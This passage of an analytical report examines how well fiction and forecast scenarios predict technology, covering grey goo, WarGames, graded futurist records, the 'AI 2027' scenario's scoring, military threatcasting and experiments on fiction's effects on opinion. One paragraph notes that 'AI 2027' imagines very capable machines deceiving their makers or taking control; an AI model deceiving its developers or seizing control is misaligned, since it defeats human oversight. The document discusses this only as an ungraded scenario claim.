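The alarm about grey goo began in a work of non-fiction. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed building things atom by atom with microscopic machines, some of which could copy themselves. He calculated that if one such machine made a copy every thousand seconds, and each copy did the same, there would be 2³⁶ of them, or about 69 billion, after ten hours. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, if they could find enough material. Drexler warned that replicators able to live on ordinary matter might escape by accident and consume every living thing, a scenario that became known as "grey goo".

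Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, took up the warning in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay in Wired in April 2000. He argued that scientists should give up certain kinds of research. Two years later, Michael Crichton published *Prey*, a novel in which swarms of tiny machines escape from a laboratory in the Nevada desert and learn to hunt.

The chemist Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, thought the idea was impossible. He argued that any "fingers" small enough to move single atoms would also be made of atoms, so they would be too thick and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that his design did not use such fingers. The doubling calculation could not settle the dispute, because it shows only how fast the machines would multiply once somebody had built the first one and found material for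 it to consume.

In 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine nanotechnology. They reported in July 2004 that they had found no evidence that anyone could build self-replicating machines of this kind in the foreseeable future. They were more worried about nanoparticles, which companies were already making and whose effects on the lungs nobody understood very well. They recommended avoiding the release of nanoparticles into the environment as far as possible until more was known.

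By then Drexler had changed his emphasis. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, a 2004 paper with Chris Phoenix, he argued that a manufacturer would have no reason to build a machine that could feed itself and reproduce in the wild, because a small factory, fixed in place and supplied with prepared chemicals, would be simpler and more efficient. He therefore no longer claimed that an ordinary industrial accident would produce grey goo, but he still held that someone could make it deliberately, though with difficulty. He also said he wished he had never used the term.

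Crichton's *Prey* made the danger more familiar, but it can't have been the source of the worry, which was already sixteen years old. Someone who dismissed grey goo in 2002 because it sounded like the novel would have reached roughly the Royal Society's conclusion without any of its reasons, and could just as easily have dismissed the risk from nanoparticles in the same way.

### "WarGames"

In the film *WarGames*, released in June 1983, a teenager in Seattle dials one telephone number after another looking for unreleased computer games. He gets into a military computer that controls America's nuclear missiles and starts what he takes to be a game called Global Thermonuclear War. The computer prepares to launch the real missiles.

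President Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David that weekend. The journalist Fred Kaplan describes what happened next in *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyber warfare. A few days later, at a White House meeting about nuclear weapons, Reagan described the plot and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like it could really happen. Vessey looked into it and told the president a week later that the problem was much worse than he thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, a policy for protecting the government's computers and communications.

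As with Wells and Soddy, the best part of the plot came from an expert. The screenwriters had consulted Willis Ware, a RAND Corporation engineer who had been warning since 1967 that computers with remote access were not secure. The officials who knew this had not made it a priority for the president.

Vessey's answer confirmed only one part of the film, that outsiders could get into military computers. It did not show that one of those computers could start a war, since launching missiles was the job of officers, not a computer. The directive dealt with computer security, so people could think it worthwhile without believing the rest of the plot.

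The film only prompted Reagan to ask a question, and people who could inspect the computers answered it. They would have found the same thing if nobody had made the film. That is the important difference from 1909, when many of the reports that reached Edmonds would not have existed without the stories they seemed to confirm.

The answer was sound, but the policy that followed wasn't necessarily good. The directive gave the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, a large role in protecting civilian computers as well as military ones. Many members of Congress disliked this, and in 1987 Congress passed a law making a civilian agency responsible for most civilian systems.

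### Why famous cases can't give a rate

One case is enough to refute a claim that something never happens. The admirals show that experienced professionals can fail to recognize a real danger, and the events of 1909 show that a serious government can be taken in by a thriller. But the five cases can't show how often either happens, because people remember them for how they turned out.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that experts have dismissed 1,000 warnings in fiction and that ten of these later came true. An admiral who scoffs at submarines three years before they nearly starve his country is memorable, so suppose that people remember eight of the ten. Few people remember an expert who dismissed a danger that never arrived, so suppose that they remember only ten of the other 990. A historian who collects the remembered cases will find that the experts were wrong in eight of eighteen, or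 44 per cent, although they were wrong in only 1 per cent of all the cases.

People also forget false alarms that have no lasting effect. *In Service of Empire*, an article published by the CIA, gives three hundred as a conservative estimate of the number of spy novels printed between 1901 and 1914. Historians still discuss one of them, *Spies of the Kaiser*, largely because of its connection to the founding of MI5. Hardly anyone has checked whether the others had any effect, or whether a few described real German methods fairly accurately.

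Authors can also get credit for foresight they didn't have. *Science Fiction: The Cloudy Crystal Ball*, a Scientific American article, discusses a story its writer once published about an organization that spreads false ideas and tracks them through the media. Sixteen years later, the story looked like a prediction of fake news. The writer says it was a parody of popular culture and that most successful predictions in science fiction are accidental.

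Other predictions in fiction come from the science of the day. The astronomer Elizabeth Stanway, writing in the University of Warwick's *Prescience, Prediction, Extrapolation and Inspiration* (2026), dislikes lists of "eerily specific" predictions because they make reasoning from known facts look like second sight. As an April Fools' joke, she had counted how often old science fiction magazines named each constellation as a home of alien life and suggested that astronomers look there. Cygnus ranked high, mostly because of one pair of stars, 61 Cygni. In 1942 astronomers thought they had found signs of a giant planet there, but better data later ruled it out. Writers who agree may all be relying on the same scientist, who may be wrong.

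Even a case that historians understand well may be a poor guide to the next one. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) studied the making of the atomic bomb for lessons about other powerful technologies, and he points out that the same process might not turn out the same way twice. He compares its history to another traveller's account of a journey "in a nearby land", which can warn you of dangers you hadn't considered but is not a map of where you are going. Someone planning for a new technology can learn from Szilard that an expert's "never" may be proved wrong in only five years. To find out how often that happens, someone would have to record many warnings and dismissals before knowing how they turned out, and then score all of them.

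## How well writers' and scenario authors' forecasts have turned out

The best-known attempt to score science fiction writers as forecasters used predictions from their nonfiction books, essays and interviews rather than their fiction. Holden Karnofsky reported the results for Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity. A common objection was that people can't foresee anything so far ahead, so he commissioned Arb Research, a small research firm, to find out how some earlier long-range predictions had turned out.

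### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Karnofsky wanted forecasters who had not become famous for being right, so he looked up "the Big Three of science fiction", a phrase he vaguely remembered, and took the three names he found. Arb gathered 475 files, about a third of the writers' nonfiction, and used both software and reading to pick out the predictions. Its staff and contractors marked each one as right, wrong, or in between (ambiguous or a near miss). They also recorded how far ahead it reached and whether it concerned technology alone or technology's effects on the economy or culture. They rated its difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something no existing trend pointed to. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually gave them the average time span of the same writer's dated ones.

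Arb puts strict accuracy about technology at 57 per cent for Asimov, 48 per cent for Clarke and 36 per cent for Heinlein. Karnofsky's figures are higher. He counts only predictions for at least thirty years ahead, and he excludes ambiguous ones and near misses from the total. The last column below includes both as failures.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, as Karnofsky counts | Right, out of all |
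|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 | 4 | 8 | 73% | 48% |
| Clarke | 85 | 82 | 29 | 51% | 43% |
| Heinlein | 14 | 20 | 6 | 41% | 35% |

Asimov comes first and Heinlein last whichever way one counts, but Asimov's lead over Clarke shrinks from 22 points to 4.

Some of the forecasts were impressively accurate. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though people would be planning a manned expedition. He also predicted that telephones would have screens for reading documents and books. But he expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground. Clarke predicted in 1964 that satellites would let people reach their friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where they were, but in 1949 he had predicted robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983. Heinlein wrote in one place that we would probably still be looking for a cure for the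 common cold, and in another that we would have conquered it.

None of these figures measures how often things in the writers' stories came true, so a reader can't take 57 per cent as the chance that a machine in one of Asimov's novels will exist, let alone that a disaster in one will happen.

### Fine or poor?

Karnofsky concluded that the record looks "fine". He called the three writers mediocre as a group but not hopeless, and noted that they were mostly guessing off the cuff. Dan Luu, a programmer and blogger, judged a different group much more harshly. He took Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and assessed those whose predictions were old enough and clear enough to grade. The inventor Ray Kurzweil got 7 per cent right, the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10 per cent.

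Much of the gap comes from grading different people. Luu also looked at Arb's data and accepts that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein did significantly better than the futurists he graded, even if near misses count as misses. But he thinks Karnofsky "rounds up" at every opportunity, and their dispute shows how much a score depends on choices that aren't visible in the percentage.

Arb and Luu treat vague predictions differently. Arb marked as right a statement that something "may well" happen, and also a question about whether computers would make professional sport less interesting. Luu would have scored neither. If a forecaster says only that something may happen, its failure to happen doesn't refute the forecast. But although Luu criticizes futurists for being too certain, his method gives no credit to a futurist who admits to being unsure without stating a probability. It also scores a prediction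 the same way whether the machine arrives a year late or never arrives.

The difficulty of the predictions matters just as much. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his public bets, mostly by betting against people who had made wild claims. That takes good judgement, but as Luu points out, Caplan's method would never predict a big change until it was very likely. Karnofsky thinks getting half of one's predictions right is impressive if they weren't obvious. On the predictions that Arb rated 4 or 5 for difficulty, leaving out the unclear ones, Asimov was right on 10 of 21, Clarke on 14 of 24 and Heinlein on 1 of 17. Those ratings are guesses, made decades later, about what seemed obvious at the time. Luu adds that boldness shouldn't excuse a poor score when only the dull predictions came true. Kurzweil correctly forecast that no great economic collapse would end growth, but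 one of his bolder forecasts, that life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year by 2011, was wrong.

The result also depends on who does the grading. Kurzweil has claimed an accuracy of 86 per cent. Luu got his 7 per cent by grading a list that one of Kurzweil's business partners had cited in support of that claim. In another exercise, volunteers from LessWrong rated 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. Karnofsky used the share of all their ratings that fell into each category. Luu objects that these shares mean very little because the volunteers chose which predictions to skip. When he averaged the ratings for each prediction instead, only 3 of the 105 came out as "true" and 32 as "false". But a few dissenters can pull a prediction's average into the middle of the scale, as happened with one about cochlear implants that Luu himself counts among Kurzweil's successes.

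Even deciding what counts as a prediction is hard. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had language models repeat Arb's work on one newspaper article by Asimov. One model found from 6 to 17 predictions across several runs. A more consistent model found 15 in a typical run. Ten of these matched predictions on Arb's list, and the model gave seven of the ten the same score as Arb.

How good a forecasting record looks also depends on how sure the forecasters were. Karnofsky describes an assessment that judged about 45 per cent of the forecasts in *The Year 2000*, a book by the professional futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, to be accurate. A colleague of his read Kahn and Wiener as claiming to be 90 to 95 per cent sure, and so concluded that they had been grossly overconfident. If they had claimed to be 45 per cent sure, the same results would have made them look excellent.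 Karnofsky therefore thinks past forecasters were often overconfident but still had something useful to say.

I think Karnofsky is right that the three writers refute the strongest version of the objection, that nobody can say anything worthwhile about technology thirty years ahead. But we can't infer from their hit rates how probable any particular forecast about AI is. Karnofsky also argues that AI would deserve attention even if today's forecasts were only as good as Heinlein's. That may be true, but only because so much is at stake, and Heinlein's record isn't evidence of that. Luu also doubts that today's forecasts are much more careful than the old ones. He complains that people make up a number, put it into an elaborate model and attach a probability to the result.

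### Who did better, and what happened to the pessimists

Luu looked for people who had forecast well and found some outside futurism. Steve Yegge, a former Amazon programmer, made nine scorable predictions about computing in 2004 and got about half right. Memos that Bill Gates and other Microsoft executives wrote in the 1990s are too vague about dates to score, but Luu thinks they describe the coming internet uncannily well. These people knew their subject in detail and were critical of their own mistakes, while the futurists mostly applied one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to everything. Luu chose the successful forecasters from memory, which he admits could have biased the comparison. Still, his finding fits the historical cases, in which the best parts of *WarGames* and Wells's novel came from experts.

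He also warns against treating a lucky prediction as evidence of understanding. Dixon correctly predicted in 1998 that people serious about protecting their data would copy it to computers in other cities. His reason was that a backup would take thousands of floppy disks. But people could already buy disks that held at least fifty times as much, and they chose online backup because it was more convenient. A scorer who looks only at the outcome would miss that Dixon's reasoning was wrong.

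Most of these futurists were optimists, so their failures don't show that warnings are usually wrong. Luu took a quicker, less formal look at famous pessimists and found them no more accurate. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s no matter what anyone did. When this didn't happen, Ehrlich changed the text to "1970s and 1980s", and later denied ever making predictions.

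### Technologies in novels

Researchers at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow have built a database of more than 1,300 fictional products from over 100 works by authors from 17 countries, which Maibakh describes in *Technologies of the Future in Post-1990 Science Fiction*. A language model picked out the products from each book, and researchers checked its work. Each product has a score from 1 to 5 for how close it is to existing, where 5 means that somebody has already built it.

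Among authors with at least ten products, Michael Crichton has the highest average, 3.94. Among types of technology, media has the highest, 4.03. Autonomous weaponry is one of the two largest categories, with 104 products, and fighting wars with advanced or autonomous weapons is the most common need that the products serve. Maibakh says that writers with technical backgrounds who set their stories in the near future tend to score higher, which agrees with what Luu found about experts.

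The study doesn't report what percentage of inventions came true, though, and its averages can't substitute for that figure. The researchers told the model to expect at least five to ten technologies in every hundred pages, which would bias it towards finding some in books that hardly contain any. They also told it to rely only on the text of the book, yet asked it how close each invention was to reality, which can't be determined from a novel alone. People later checked the answers, but Maibakh doesn't report how often they disagreed with the model or with each other. The researchers chose books that had won prizes, sold well or become films, so we can learn little from the sample about less successful science fiction.

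Even with a better method, the score wouldn't measure risk. A thriller's score rises when somebody builds a delivery drone like the one in the book, whether or not anybody ever uses a drone to attack a city. Crichton's high average doesn't mean that swarms of tiny machines like those in *Prey* are likely to escape from a laboratory.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Some authors write stories about the future that they want readers to check later against what happened. In August 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, the American AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", which describes AI progress year by year from 2022 to 2026. He wrote his best guess for 2022, treated it as true when writing his guess for 2023, and continued this way through 2026.

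In 2025 a reader went through the first three years and graded every statement that seemed to be a meaningful prediction:

| Year described | Predictions graded | Right | Wrong | Partly right or ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 2024 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| All three | 35 | 19 | 7 | 9 |

(The published totals for the last two columns are 6 and 8, but the rows add up to 7 and 9.) The share of predictions that were completely right falls from 78 per cent for 2022 to 50 per cent for 2023 and 44 per cent for 2024. One would expect this decline, because each year's predictions rest on guesses about the year before. The overall share is 54 per cent, higher than any of Arb's three writers managed across all their subjects, but Asimov was looking 36 years ahead on average and Kokotajlo only one to three.

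The grader spent about an hour on it, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores in response to comments on a first version from Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo. Another grader might well have produced different totals. For example, in the essay, excitement about AI begins to fade in 2024 because the hopes of the previous two years have not come true. The grader considered this one of the worst misses, but someone who read the grading thought it was exactly right.

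Kokotajlo reviewed his own essay in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had expected companies to go beyond making their models bigger and let them run longer before answering, write notes to themselves and work together in "bureaucracies". This fairly describes the reasoning models and teams of agents that followed. He also foresaw the American restrictions on selling chips to China, but he expected them in 2024 and they came in 2022. He thinks getting so many of the years right was partly luck.

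His biggest miss was propaganda. In the essay, governments and political parties use AI to manipulate opinion so effectively that by 2026 liberals and conservatives in the West rely on separate sets of technology. Kokotajlo says he "basically missed this", although he isn't sure how much hidden manipulation goes on. He expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, but it got worse because new factories take so long to build. He also thought companies would create agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, in which players negotiate and betray one another, but companies trained them mainly on mathematics, programming and web research. Some of his forecasts were too cautious. He expected hundreds of millions of people to be talking regularly to chatbots by 2026, and he now puts the number in the billions.

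The propaganda story was the most dramatic part of the essay and the part most like a warning. One miss can't establish a pattern, but good-story bias would produce this kind of error.

Kokotajlo gives two reasons for writing a story instead of a list of probabilities. Working through the details can show that something you had dismissed makes sense at every step, or that a future you had expected has plot holes you can't fix. It can also raise questions that nobody has asked. He wondered what chatbots would say about their own feelings, and how companies would train them to answer, only when he got to the part of his story where chatbots have millions of users. He regards writing stories as a complement to ordinary forecasting, and he admits that a full story is much less likely to be true than a few specific claims.

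Scott Alexander, a blogger who later helped Kokotajlo write another scenario, wrote of Kokotajlo's essay in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that "He got it all right", and then listed exceptions. The essay is a remarkable success, but people chose to grade it partly because it had already begun to look good, as happened with Conan Doyle's submarines. To judge how surprising its success is, we would need to know how many other people wrote such detailed stories about AI in 2021 and how theirs turned out.

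### How the authors wrote "AI 2027"

Kokotajlo's next scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), attracted far more attention. Published on 3 April 2025, it describes a company that automates its own programming and then the rest of its research, until it has machines far more capable than people. The race between companies and countries continues in one ending, and people slow it down in the other. Kokotajlo and his colleagues drew on past trends, war games, expert comments and Kokotajlo's experience at OpenAI. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, then threw away the finished draft and did it again. They say their goal was accurate prediction, so it is fair to judge the scenario as a forecast.

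The year in the title was the authors' single most likely year when they published, but their medians were somewhat later, as they explained in a note added that November. (A median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened.) If somebody gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance and each of the eight years after it 10 per cent, 2027 is the most likely year even though the event will probably come later. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. He also said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but specific ones give people something to examine even when they are unlikely.

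The forecasters disagreed among themselves too. FutureSearch (2025), a company that co-wrote the forecast of when AI would outperform the best human programmers, expected this to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did. Outside the project, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismissed the scenario, and many readers told the authors it felt like science fiction.

The most detailed technical criticism came in June 2025 from a pseudonymous critic. AI 2027 had extrapolated the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In one version of the model, each doubling of that length takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 5 months, the second takes 4.5, the third 4.05 and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 50 months. The predicted task length therefore becomes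 infinite after 50 months whether AI starts with tasks that take an hour or a second, so this assumption settles most of the forecast before today's AI abilities are considered.

The critic also found that a graph the authors had shared did not match their model. The authors corrected the error but defended the idea that later doublings would come faster. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, said the method had "huge weaknesses", because the forecast changes enormously with how much the doublings speed up, and people disagree strongly about that. The project now gives more weight to estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

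### Scoring "AI 2027"

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that measurable progress was going at roughly 65 per cent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that speed, something the scenario places a year after publication would take about eighteen months.

The gaps between forecast and outcome varied a lot by subject. The scenario predicted that by mid-2025 the best AI system would score 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test that involves fixing real software faults. The best score rose from 72 per cent at the time of writing to only 74.5 per cent by mid-2025, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast, reaching an annual rate of about $20 billion instead of $18 billion, but its market value reached $500 billion four months late. The length of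 programming tasks that AI could complete grew at 66 per cent of the pace shown in the faulty graph but 104 per cent of the pace the model actually implied, so the graphing error the critic had identified also affected how accurate the forecast appeared.

The authors' overall figure depends on how they averaged. Seven of their fifteen numerical predictions concerned computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule. Weighting all fifteen equally gives 75 per cent. The authors preferred to average by subject, which makes their record look worse. That is somewhat reassuring, because they graded their own predictions.

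They judged most of the scenario's descriptions to be on pace as well. For example, AI agents appeared in mid-2025, and few people used them at first. They acknowledge that some of these predictions were easy. One described the written rules that companies give their models, which existed before the scenario came out. They also overestimated the leading company's advantage. In the scenario it is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but in early 2026 they estimated the real lead at no more than two months.

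*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review of the scenario, found in September 2025 that the predictions for August had essentially come true about a month late, and treated this as strong support. But the scenario had been out for only about five months by the end of August, so a month's delay means that events took about a fifth longer than predicted.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent, depending on the measures used, and took 75 per cent as its working figure. The two gradings aren't strictly comparable, because the authors had dropped some old predictions, including those about test scores in mid-2025. One of them had also explained, in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, that OpenAI's market value had caught up with the scenario's forecast after growing at only 44 per cent of the predicted speed. The least accurate numerical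 prediction was now the one about public attention to AI. The authors also found no sign that the Chinese government had merged its companies' AI projects, which happens in mid-2026 in the scenario.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published a further update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, on 10 November. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that progress at the AI company Anthropic was about twice as fast as in the past, and that most of the acceleration came from AI itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate that this puts the acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. In February, acceleration from AI had been one of the measures on which the world was furthest behind it. They all now expect that in 2027 a company will probably have AI that it would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers, unless people deliberately slow things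 down. Their estimate depends heavily on one evaluation of one company, and they published it quickly because they considered it urgent.

The authors' expected dates moved later during 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. Taken together, these revisions look more like responses to evidence than attempts to defend the year in the scenario's title, though someone who heard only the latest date might suspect the latter. They also suggest that any single date from these authors deserves wide error bars.

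Nobody has yet been able to grade the part of the scenario that frightens people, in which very capable machines deceive their makers or take control. The predictions graded so far are about test scores, money, computing power and products. A good record on these gives us some reason to trust the authors' judgement, but the claims about deception and control need their own arguments. When Collier asked how much the success of the 2021 essay should raise her confidence in "AI 2027", Kokotajlo answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." He pointed out that the newer scenario covers a shorter period but includes more technological changes, some with no close precedent.

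### How other forecasters did

A score of 65 or 75 per cent is more informative when compared with the scores of people who didn't write a story. The AI Digest, a website about AI, asked people to forecast AI progress during 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses their answers. Epoch AI worked on the analysis with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, whose own scenario is part of the comparison.

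The respondents predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would be 88 per cent by the end of 2025, but it was 81. "AI 2027" was also too optimistic about this benchmark in its forecast for the middle of the year. The respondents underestimated the combined income of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two, while "AI 2027" was only about 10 per cent too low on OpenAI's. The two sets of questions don't quite match in date or subject, so we can't tell from these results who forecast better. But people giving ordinary numerical answers made at least one error of the same kind as the scenario writers, and a larger one about income.

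Over a longer period, the most common mistake was to underestimate progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares various groups' forecasts with eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting political events, and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts came closer but still expected slower progress than occurred. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, but Todd says that reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have worked fairly well. Todd's own forecasts, which some readers had dismissed as hype, also underestimated progress.

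In mid-January 2026, Planned Obsolescence made predictions about what AI would do that year (*hurtling through 2026*, 2026). By early March, its forecast about the length of software tasks already looked too cautious.

"AI 2027" therefore overestimated the pace of AI progress, which most forecasters had underestimated. Events in its first year moved at about two thirds of the speed it predicted. But somebody who dismissed it in April 2025 as science fiction, and expected AI to go on much as before, would have made a bigger mistake than somebody who accepted its general direction and allowed extra time.

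### Stories that armies commission

Armed forces also commission stories about the future, usually to prepare for threats rather than to predict events. Maibakh's slides mention that the French military has used science fiction writers to explore subjects that would be unethical to study directly, such as lethal autonomous weapons, and that the British Ministry of Defence has commissioned stories about wars with AI and quantum computers. The slides include no results from either exercise.

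For the French project, Red Team Défense, the defence ministry's innovation agency recruited about ten science fiction writers and illustrators to imagine threats to France between 2030 and 2060. Scientists and military experts helped keep the stories plausible, and officers then considered how the armed forces might respond. The ministry published some of the scenarios and kept others secret. Nobody can yet say whether the threats will arrive, because 2030 is more than three years away, and outsiders cannot check the secret scenarios.

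In the United States, the Army Cyber Institute at West Point and Arizona State University have used a method called threatcasting, which the futurist Brian David Johnson developed. Participants listen to experts and then split into small groups. Each group invents a specific person who faces a threat in a specific place about ten years ahead. It then works backwards to identify what would have to happen first. Some of these steps are "gates", which defenders can control, and others are "flags", signs beyond their control that the threat is getting closer.

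A group working on the drone city might imagine a nurse walking to work in 2036 when the fleet starts attacking the street. A rule requiring two keys for every software update would be a gate, and criminals openly selling stolen signing keys would be a flag.

An early threatcasting workshop in 2016 looked ahead to 2026, so someone could now count how many of its flags appeared. Counting how many of the disasters happened would be less fair. If the delivery company reads the nurse's story, adds a second key and never suffers a hijacking, a scorer who looks only at outcomes will record a failed prediction. To judge the prediction fairly, the scorer would have to find out what the company changed and why, and whether any thief had tried to get past the second key.

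## Experiments on what stories do to readers and to language models

People who call a warning science fiction often assume that films have made the public afraid. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst quoted by the Estonian security think tank ICDS (2018), asked whether we would fear autonomous weapons if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films. We can't observe the last forty years without those films, but researchers can choose at random who sees a story, then ask everyone the same questions. Because chance alone decides who sees the story, if the answers of those who saw it and those who didn't differ by more than luck could explain, the difference must come from the story.

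### "Killer robots" or "autonomous weapons"

Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons call the weapons "killer robots", and opponents accuse the campaigners of using film images to scare people. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether the label has that effect, and they summarize their paper, *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), on the politics site Good Authority. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, asking some about "killer robots" and others about "autonomous weapons". They also asked everyone which films and series they had seen from a list of popular titles, several of them about killer robots. Half the sample answered this before the weapons questions, which would remind them of the films, and half answered it afterwards.

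Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. Carpenter had already described the wording test on the blog Duck of Minerva, apparently using the same survey, so the two reports shouldn't count as independent results. Nearly 40 per cent of respondents strongly opposed the weapons, and a majority supported a campaign to ban them whether or not its name mentioned killer robots.

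With about 500 people in each group, a difference must be roughly six percentage points to be distinguishable from chance, so the survey makes a large effect unlikely but could have missed a small one. It also leaves Scharre's question open because it tested the effect of reading a phrase once, not of growing up with the films. If most Americans already think of the Terminator when they read "autonomous weapon", the more lurid label would have no further effect, and the films may have influenced both groups equally.

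Young and Carpenter found that people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons. This doesn't show that the films changed their minds, because the study didn't randomly assign how much science fiction people had seen. People who already distrust machines may enjoy films about dangerous ones, or an interest in technology may lead people both to watch the films and to worry about the weapons.

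However, the order of the questions was random, and heavy viewers were even more opposed when the questions about films came first. That is better evidence of cause and effect, but it shows only that reminding enthusiasts of films can change their survey answers, not that the films gave them their opinions. Researchers who divide a sample into enough groups will also find an effect in one of them by chance, so somebody should repeat the test with more enthusiasts.

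When respondents explained their views in their own words, only a few mentioned science fiction. openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* reports that opposition to killer robots was most concentrated among highly educated people, well-informed people and the military, groups one wouldn't expect to be easily scared. But people don't always know where their opinions come from, so their explanations are weak evidence.

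Information about the weapons did change some minds. Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, asked some respondents to assume that autonomous weapons would protect American troops and work better than the alternatives, and these people were somewhat less opposed. Carpenter describes his experiment in Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016). She found the result unsurprising and objected to what Horowitz inferred from it about the public conscience. (She has also interviewed campaigners about science fiction, for *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*.)

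### Rebels on film

A story can have more effect than a label. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), by Calvert Jones and Celia Paris, reports three experiments with dystopian fiction, meaning stories set in a frightening and usually oppressive society. In the first, conducted online with 272 adults, some participants read an extract from *The Hunger Games* or *Divergent*, novels in which young people rebel against a cruel elite, and then watched scenes from the film version. Others read and watched nothing. All of them rated how far certain actions are justified against a government that people see as unjust, from 0 (never) to 100 (always).

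About 700 students took part in the other two experiments. The table combines all three experiments and compares the average ratings of people given *The Hunger Games* with those of people given no story. These two groups had 550 people in total.

| Action | No story | *The Hunger Games* |
|---|---|---|
| Civil disobedience | 74 | 73 |
| Damaging property | 28 | 34 |
| Cyber-attacks | 30 | 34 |
| Violent protest | 21 | 27 |
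| Armed rebellion | 20 | 27 |

In an account on Good Authority, Jones and Paris describe rises of seven to eight percentage points in people's willingness to justify violence. These figures are shifts in the average position on a slider from "never" to "always", not the share of people who came to see armed rebellion as justified. Even after the story, the average was much closer to "never".

The second and third experiments tested other explanations. In the second, one group watched violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* series, which has no oppressive government, to test whether any violent film would have the same effect. Their ratings didn't rise significantly. In the third, one group read and watched real news about protests in Thailand in 2013 and 2014, with tear gas, water cannons and bloody injuries. This also had little effect.

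The third experiment is weaker than that account suggests. Jones and Paris's online appendix shows that people given *The Hunger Games* rated violent protest and armed rebellion 5 points higher than people given no story, and neither difference was statistically significant. Compared with people given the Thai news, they rated violent protest 7 points higher and armed rebellion 6 points higher, though the 6-point difference wasn't significant at the usual level. Jones and Paris also used one-tailed tests, which check for a difference only in the direction the researcher expects, so a difference in that direction more easily counts as significant. Participants gave all their ratings soon after the story, and the ratings measured opinions, not behaviour. Jones and Paris say that dystopian fiction by itself is highly unlikely to make anyone protest in the street.

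They also tested whether trust in politicians fell, the effect people usually blame on gloomy fiction, and found no drop. Average trust was 39 out of 100 with *The Hunger Games* and 37 without it.

The label "killer robots" had no visible effect on opinions, and exposure to *The Hunger Games* had a modest one. These results are compatible, because *The Hunger Games* presents a kind of argument about when violence is justified, which is what the students had to rate, while the label presents no argument. The findings conflict more directly on who is affected. Young and Carpenter found a reaction only among science fiction enthusiasts, but the effect of *The Hunger Games* was not clearly larger for people who already knew the series. However, the estimate of that difference is so uncertain that the true difference could be as large as the main effect.

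### A film with a friendly robot

Science fiction can also make a technology more familiar. Appel, Krause and colleagues, in *Meaning Through Fiction*, randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two full-length films. In *Robot and Frank*, an ageing jewel thief with failing memory befriends the robot that looks after him. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, journalists interview a man who says he is building a time machine. Afterwards the students answered questions about robots that care for elderly people.

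The students who had seen *Robot and Frank* had a clearer idea of what such robots would do, by a full point on a five-point scale, but they were hardly more willing to use one. The difference in willingness was 0.16 points, give or take about half a point, so the film could have made them somewhat more or less willing. Both results were almost the same two weeks later.

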